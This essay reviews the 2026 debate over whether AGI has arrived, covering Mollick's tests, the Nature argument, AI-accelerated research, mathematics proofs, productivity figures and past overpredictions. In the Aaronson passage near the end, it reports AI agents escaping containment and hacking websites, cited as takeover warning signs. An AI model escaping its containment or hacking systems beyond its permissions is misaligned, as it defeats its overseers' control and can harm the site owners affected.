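The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs. Within those limits, Mollick's tests covered a wide range of tasks. Fable turned a tiny keyboard into a games console with six games at the first attempt, with no public instructions to follow. Asked to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas and read the agendas of 201 local governments. It then designed a service that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. Mollick would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students. Fable did worse when it had to rebuild a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was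 a children's game with bells to ring. Each problem took minutes to fix, but Fable did not detect any of them itself.

Mollick chose these tasks and judged the results, so they are good evidence of breadth but poor evidence of reliability. He also stopped the business at the demonstration stage. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July review of the year's evidence, the podcast host Robert Wiblin describes what happened when a company called Andon Labs let AI models run real businesses. He reports that the AI manager of a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but sometimes failed to order food. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and that of a shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. These losses don't refute Mollick, because most new cafés run by people fail too and the models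 were older than Fable 5.2. But nobody has shown that Fable could run the business it designed.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, went further than Mollick. They argued in Nature in February that AGI had already arrived:

1. People judge whether other people are intelligent by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. General intelligence requires real competence in many fields. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything, a body or a humanlike mind.
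3. Language models hold conversations that pass for human, and solve olympiad and PhD-level problems in several fields.
4. Therefore, by the standard that people apply to each other, language models have general intelligence.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation, expert performance, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They don't require the highest tier, because few people reach it. The autumn's proofs therefore add nothing essential to this argument, and anyone who accepts it should have believed in AGI before the proofs appeared.

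Several critics object that behaviour is not enough to show intelligence. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that an enormous look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without being intelligent. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that a language model's known mechanism, predicting the next piece of text, already explains its behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. Leon Bergen, one of the four co-authors in Nature, takes a different view of how much the mechanism explains, telling Johnson that people have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

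This dispute matters for deciding whether machines think, but much less for predicting what they will be able to do. If a look-up table could do an accountant's job, an employer wouldn't care that it was unintelligent.

A more practical objection is that the same test result doesn't imply the same abilities in a machine as in a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns. In people, mental abilities tend to go together, so somebody who wins an olympiad medal could almost certainly learn to manage a café. The same medal is much weaker evidence that an AI could. Similar results can also hide a difference. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe language models that often agreed with people about which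 news sources were reliable, but gave confident verdicts on thin evidence when people held back.

Chen and colleagues can reply that nobody is good at everything and that a mind needn't be humanlike to be general. That reply saves their claim about intelligence, but it means they can't infer a wide range of abilities from a few achievements. If machines' abilities don't go together the way people's usually do, testers have to check them one by one. The philosopher Daniel Story noticed a related problem in Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, then dismiss tasks that involve a body on the grounds that requiring them shows a bias towards humans.

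### AI research will close the gaps

The next argument concedes that today's models fall short. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and Tom Davidson's posts contain versions of it:

1. AI already speeds up AI research.
2. Faster research produces better models, which speed up research further.
3. Research can supply whatever today's models lack.
4. Therefore AGI is near, even if current models are not close to it.

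The evidence for the first premise has improved since the summer. In July, Wiblin thought Anthropic's models had made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to the old pace, but he warned that he was relying on two data points two months apart. METR's later assessment used data from more models, and most of METR's team concluded that the pace had roughly doubled.

Other evidence for the first premise is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic reported that Mythos would have suggested a better research direction than its staff in 64% of cases, but Wiblin points out that these were cases where the staff already believed they had gone wrong. Where they thought they had chosen well, Mythos did better only 20% of the time. If staff believed they had gone wrong in one decision in ten, Mythos would do better about 24% of the time overall (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). In addition, AI judges decided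 which direction was better.

The usual objection to the second premise is that research gets harder. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some PhD work that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code, but that this productivity gain had only kept the field moving at roughly the same speed. Anthropic's research staff has also grown from tens to thousands without a comparable increase in progress.

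A simple model shows what the second premise requires. Suppose each generation of models takes r times as much research as the one before, and that having the new generation multiplies the research done per month by m. Each generation then takes r/m times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if m is greater than r. If r is 2 and m is 1.5, successive generations take 12, 16 and 21 months, so progress slows down even though AI is speeding up the research. If m is 3 instead, they take 12, 8 and just over 5 months, and an infinite number of generations would fit into three years. In reality, something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, would stop this first.

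So the argument works only if m is greater than r. A doubled pace at one company for about a year isn't enough to show that it is, especially since AI may not be the main cause.

The third premise deserves more attention than it gets. Some skills may depend on feedback that arrives slowly. A shop manager may not learn for months whether changing the stock was a good decision, and faster AI researchers can't make customers come back sooner. Someone who expects rapid progress can answer that simulated shops may be good enough for training, or that researchers will find ways for models to learn from as few examples as people do. Either might happen, but neither follows from the fact that AI now writes most of Anthropic's code.

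### Mathematics may be a special case

Three days after OpenAI released its 372 results in October, the astrophysicist Adam Frank argued that they implied little about the rest of science. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, reasons as follows:

1. Mathematics, like chess, has formal rules, and machines are good at applying formal rules step by step.
2. People chose the problems and supplied the earlier work on them.
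3. Other sciences depend on experiments, and on noticing that something exists before trying to explain it.
4. Therefore success in mathematics has limited implications elsewhere.

The claim Frank denied, that superintelligence is near, is stronger than the claim that AGI is near. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was less certain. He wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the results might be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". He thought OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell.

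Frank's comparison with chess is weak. Chess computers could only play chess, but Wiblin notes that the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was an ordinary language model with no special training for mathematics. It also wasn't inevitable that language models would be good at formal rules, since a few years ago they often got long multiplication wrong. Frank also objects that AI can't anticipate the results of new experiments, but Michael Faraday did experiments because he couldn't anticipate their results either. Einstein, as Frank himself says, relied on other people's experiments.

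The premise about who chose the problems holds up better, since people had posed every problem in OpenAI's October release.

Evidence of generality has to come from outside mathematics, and that evidence is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 had become much better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it had never trained for. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most of the AI systems built for that purpose. Fable 5.2 also made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which Mowshowitz takes as proof that it can do work AI previously could not. But on two tests of office work in which a judge evaluates the finished product, it still scored below Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5.

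Marcus (2026) drew a firmer conclusion in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*. He argued that the proof doesn't mean AGI has arrived, because AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it. This sets the bar too high, since most definitions require AGI to match human experts, and no human expert had proved the hypothesis alone either. Alpöge's guidance is a good reason not to give Claude credit for the whole proof, but needing that guidance doesn't rule out AGI.

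Sceptics have also made predictions that failed, some of them very quickly:

- In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new ones, Karpathy compared their effect on programming to an earthquake.
- In the same autumn, Wiblin recalls, many people in the industry thought AI couldn't do significant jobs until it could keep learning on the job, or until somebody found a better design. Useful agents then arrived with no obvious progress on either.
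- In early 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues described the Erdős solutions as mostly a recombination of known techniques, and said language models struggled with long tasks. The description of the Erdős problems was fair when they wrote it. By May a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, and models' time horizons kept rising quickly.

Wiblin, who is not a sceptic, was "a little bit surprised" in July that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts three months later.

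All of these failures concerned programming or mathematics, where programs can check the answers. The sceptics' own argument predicts rapid progress in such areas, so the failures don't refute its central claim. But the sceptics' further belief that existing methods were about to stall was wrong. A list of things AI can't do should therefore include the date it was written.

### The economy doesn't show it

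Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to economic data. Their argument can be put like this:

1. If an AI could do most intellectual work, businesses would use it widely.
2. Productivity would then rise unusually fast.
3. It hasn't.
4. Therefore AGI isn't here, and probably isn't close.

The latest figures support the third premise. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range over the past two years and close to the average since the 1940s.

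Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely more on a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Forecasts of this kind multiply the share of work that AI can affect by the average saving on that work. A 14% saving on 5% of the economy's work, for example, comes to 0.7%. The result is not independent evidence that AI is limited, because it depends on an assumption about what AI can do that somebody who expects AGI soon would reject.

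National productivity figures can also miss large gains in a single occupation. Suppose programmers earn 2% of all pay and AI doubles what they produce. If the extra work is as valuable as the old, total output rises by about 2%. If this happens over two years, it adds about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, which ordinary swings can easily hide.

Growth this ordinary is weak evidence against the claim that AGI is five years away, but strong evidence against the claim that businesses already use a system that does most work better and more cheaply than people. Suppose such growth had a 90% chance of appearing if AGI is decades away, and an 80% chance if it is five years away. A reader who had given the five-year claim a 20% chance should lower that only to about 18%. If businesses were already using such a system, ordinary growth might have only a 5% chance of appearing,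 so a reader who had given that claim a 20% chance should lower it to about 1%. These percentages are invented, but the contrast between the two claims doesn't depend on the exact values.

The standard reply to weak productivity figures is that people adopt new technology slowly. In *The Overhang* (September 2026), Mollick judged that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were already good enough to transform large parts of the economy, but that human systems were failing to keep up. Factories likewise took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also use that example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), but to argue that AI's effects will be gradual. Anyone who uses slow adoption to explain weak productivity figures can't then assume that AGI would transform the economy overnight.

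The lag also makes the claim hard to test, because people can use it to explain any disappointing result. A fairer test is to look at early adopters. Anthropic may have doubled its pace using AI, but the early adopters that Chen and Stratton studied produced much more code with no significant increase in finished work. Slow adoption therefore doesn't fully explain the disappointing results.

AI companies' sales suggest that customers get value from their models. In May, Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year, and Wiblin calculated that they would multiply 85-fold in a year if the growth of the previous few months continued. Fortune reported in November that growth had slowed to about 47% over the third quarter, which is still fast enough to multiply sales 4.7-fold in a year. Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach an annual rate of over $200 billion by December.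 That is less than 1% of US output, even though much of the money comes from other countries. The sales show that AI is useful, but they are much too small to be a sign of AGI in wide use.

How strongly ordinary economic growth suggests that AGI is far off also depends on how AGI would arrive. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* presents a debate between two researchers over whether AI will transform the world mainly by doing superhuman research or by being used widely across the economy. Wide use should raise growth well before the most dramatic changes, but if a few companies automate their own research first, national statistics might show almost no sign of those changes beforehand.

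### Where the real disagreement lies

Opinion about AGI has swung sharply in short periods. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin set out to explain why many experts had moved their AGI forecasts later, but the mood reversed before the video came out. By July 2026, that year's evidence had led Wiblin to expect AGI about a year sooner. Wiblin found it plausible that AI research would be fully automated in 2028, but still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Wiblin thinks four open questions explain most of the difference between people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and those who think it is 15 or more years away.

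One open question is how many skills an AI needs before it can do AI research alone. Coding isn't enough. Nobody knows whether an AI must match the most brilliant researchers, or whether a huge number of fast, mediocre AIs would do. How much weight the evidence from Anthropic's code deserves depends on the answer, and nothing since July has provided one.

Another question is whether current models lack some crucial ability that current training can't provide. Wiblin suggests two candidates, learning from few examples and original insight. Both look less like barriers now that GPT-6 Astra has learned the ARC-AGI-3 games so efficiently and mathematicians have seen the October proofs. But the games and mathematics both have fixed rules, so these abilities may not carry over to less structured tasks.

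Wiblin also asks how far training on checkable tasks improves other kinds of work. If the effect is strong, existing methods may be enough to reach AGI. If it is weak, AI could become a superhuman programmer and remain a mediocre manager. Wiblin's evidence runs from tidy tasks to messy ones:

| Test | Earlier result | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval: single, well-specified tasks from 44 professions | The best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time. | Graders preferred the human answer less than 5% of the time. |
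| Vending-Bench 2: a simulated vending business that starts with $500 | About $1,000 | About $10,000. The test's designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. |
| AA-Briefcase: a month's work in fields such as product management | None | The best model completed everything in about 3% of tasks. |

Models improved on both tests that have an earlier result, but the table can't show which kind of ability is growing faster, because a rise from 40% to 95% and a rise from $1,000 to $10,000 have no common unit. People graded the original GDPval answers and AI graded the later ones, which may have inflated the later scores. Wiblin considers the lack of a comparison between tidy and messy work one of the most important gaps in AI forecasting.

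The last question is how much a shortage of computing power would hold research back once AI had replaced the researchers. Wiblin thinks the pace might only double, or might rise 10- or 20-fold. The recent speed-up at Anthropic is consistent with most of that range. Wiblin also expects AI to use a huge fraction of the world's new chips by 2030. AI companies could then no longer grow by diverting chips from phones and games, and progress would probably slow unless something new had turned up.

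These four questions are separate from whether the achievements are real. Someone who accepts every proof can still not expect AGI until 2040, if they think skill at checkable tasks carries over poorly to other tasks and chips will be scarce.

### Predictions that came too early

Since AI research began, people have wrongly taken striking successes as signs that general intelligence was near. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had a program that could prove theorems in elementary logic. The next year, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

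Both specific predictions more or less came true, about thirty years late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The general prediction had a deadline of 1985 and missed it by a wide margin.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, called the underlying mistake the first-step fallacy, which is to assume that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal, so that only more of the same is needed. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

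A rising trend answers Dreyfus only if there is some reason to think that the same method will keep working on what remains, since the monkey's altitude also rises steadily until it reaches the top of the tree. Without such a reason, it isn't enough to reply that AI is long past its first step and that many measures have been rising for years. Wiblin's questions about missing abilities and carry-over address whether there is one. On the other hand, the fallacy shows only that a first step doesn't guarantee arrival, not that a particular path leads nowhere. Dreyfus himself judged poorly how far AI would get. He had been scathing about the chess programs of the time, and in 1967 he lost to one.

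In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with the game. But Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing except play chess. Experts can therefore be badly wrong about which abilities a task requires, even when they understand the task well. They could also be wrong to think that proving theorems requires general intelligence. But today's theorem provers come from the same families of models that write software and plan businesses, so their success is better evidence of generality than Deep Blue's was.

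Since 2023, people have announced some form of AGI with successive generations of models. That year, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Sébastien Bubeck and others then at Microsoft, suggested that GPT-4 could be seen as an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI, a claim that Marcus considers oversold. In April 2025, Mollick used the phrase "Jagged AGI" about OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 (quoted in Willison 2025). *AGI is Here*, a post from February 2026, claimed AGI for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

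These systems differ enormously in ability. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes, and the best models now reach 27 hours. If people announce AGI at every stage of this progress, their announcements are poor evidence of how far it has gone. The latest announcement could still be right even though earlier ones were wrong, which is a reason to judge systems by the measurements and ignore the label.

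### Tests that stop counting once a machine passes them

The opposite habit is to decide, once a machine can do a task, that the task never needed intelligence. Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, was the most famous test of machine intelligence for 75 years. Few sceptics changed their minds after researchers gave GPT-4.5 the test in March 2025, although Johnson reports that judges took the model for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the real people.

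In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even the most sceptical computer scientists would have agreed on some warning signs that AI might take over the world. These included AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites together, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize Problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people respond by naming some new sign to wait for. This is a recollection of what colleagues would have said, not a record of what they said, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who held that view.

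Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. *AGI is Here* judges February's models by what its author would have expected of AGI in 2018, and concludes that they pass. Quattrociocchi and colleagues answer such claims by arguing that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that enthusiasts have weakened it to mean high test scores.

Sceptics are sometimes right to change their test for general intelligence. After Deep Blue, it was reasonable to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, because people could see how the machine won and that it could do nothing else. Dropping a test is much harder to defend when the only new fact is that a machine has passed it. A sceptic who keeps doing this is reasoning badly, but their conclusion that AGI is far away could still be true.

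The best protection against both habits is to name a test in advance, as Wiblin did twice in July. The first test was whether a model's work on a mathematical problem included a large flash of insight, which would have changed Wiblin's mind about what the mathematics showed. Some of the October proofs, such as the one for the Unique Games Conjecture, may meet this test. The second was whether Andon Labs' shops made a profit and competed successfully with businesses run by people, which Wiblin would take as a sign that full AGI was close. In July, the San Francisco shop was losing about $10,000 a month.
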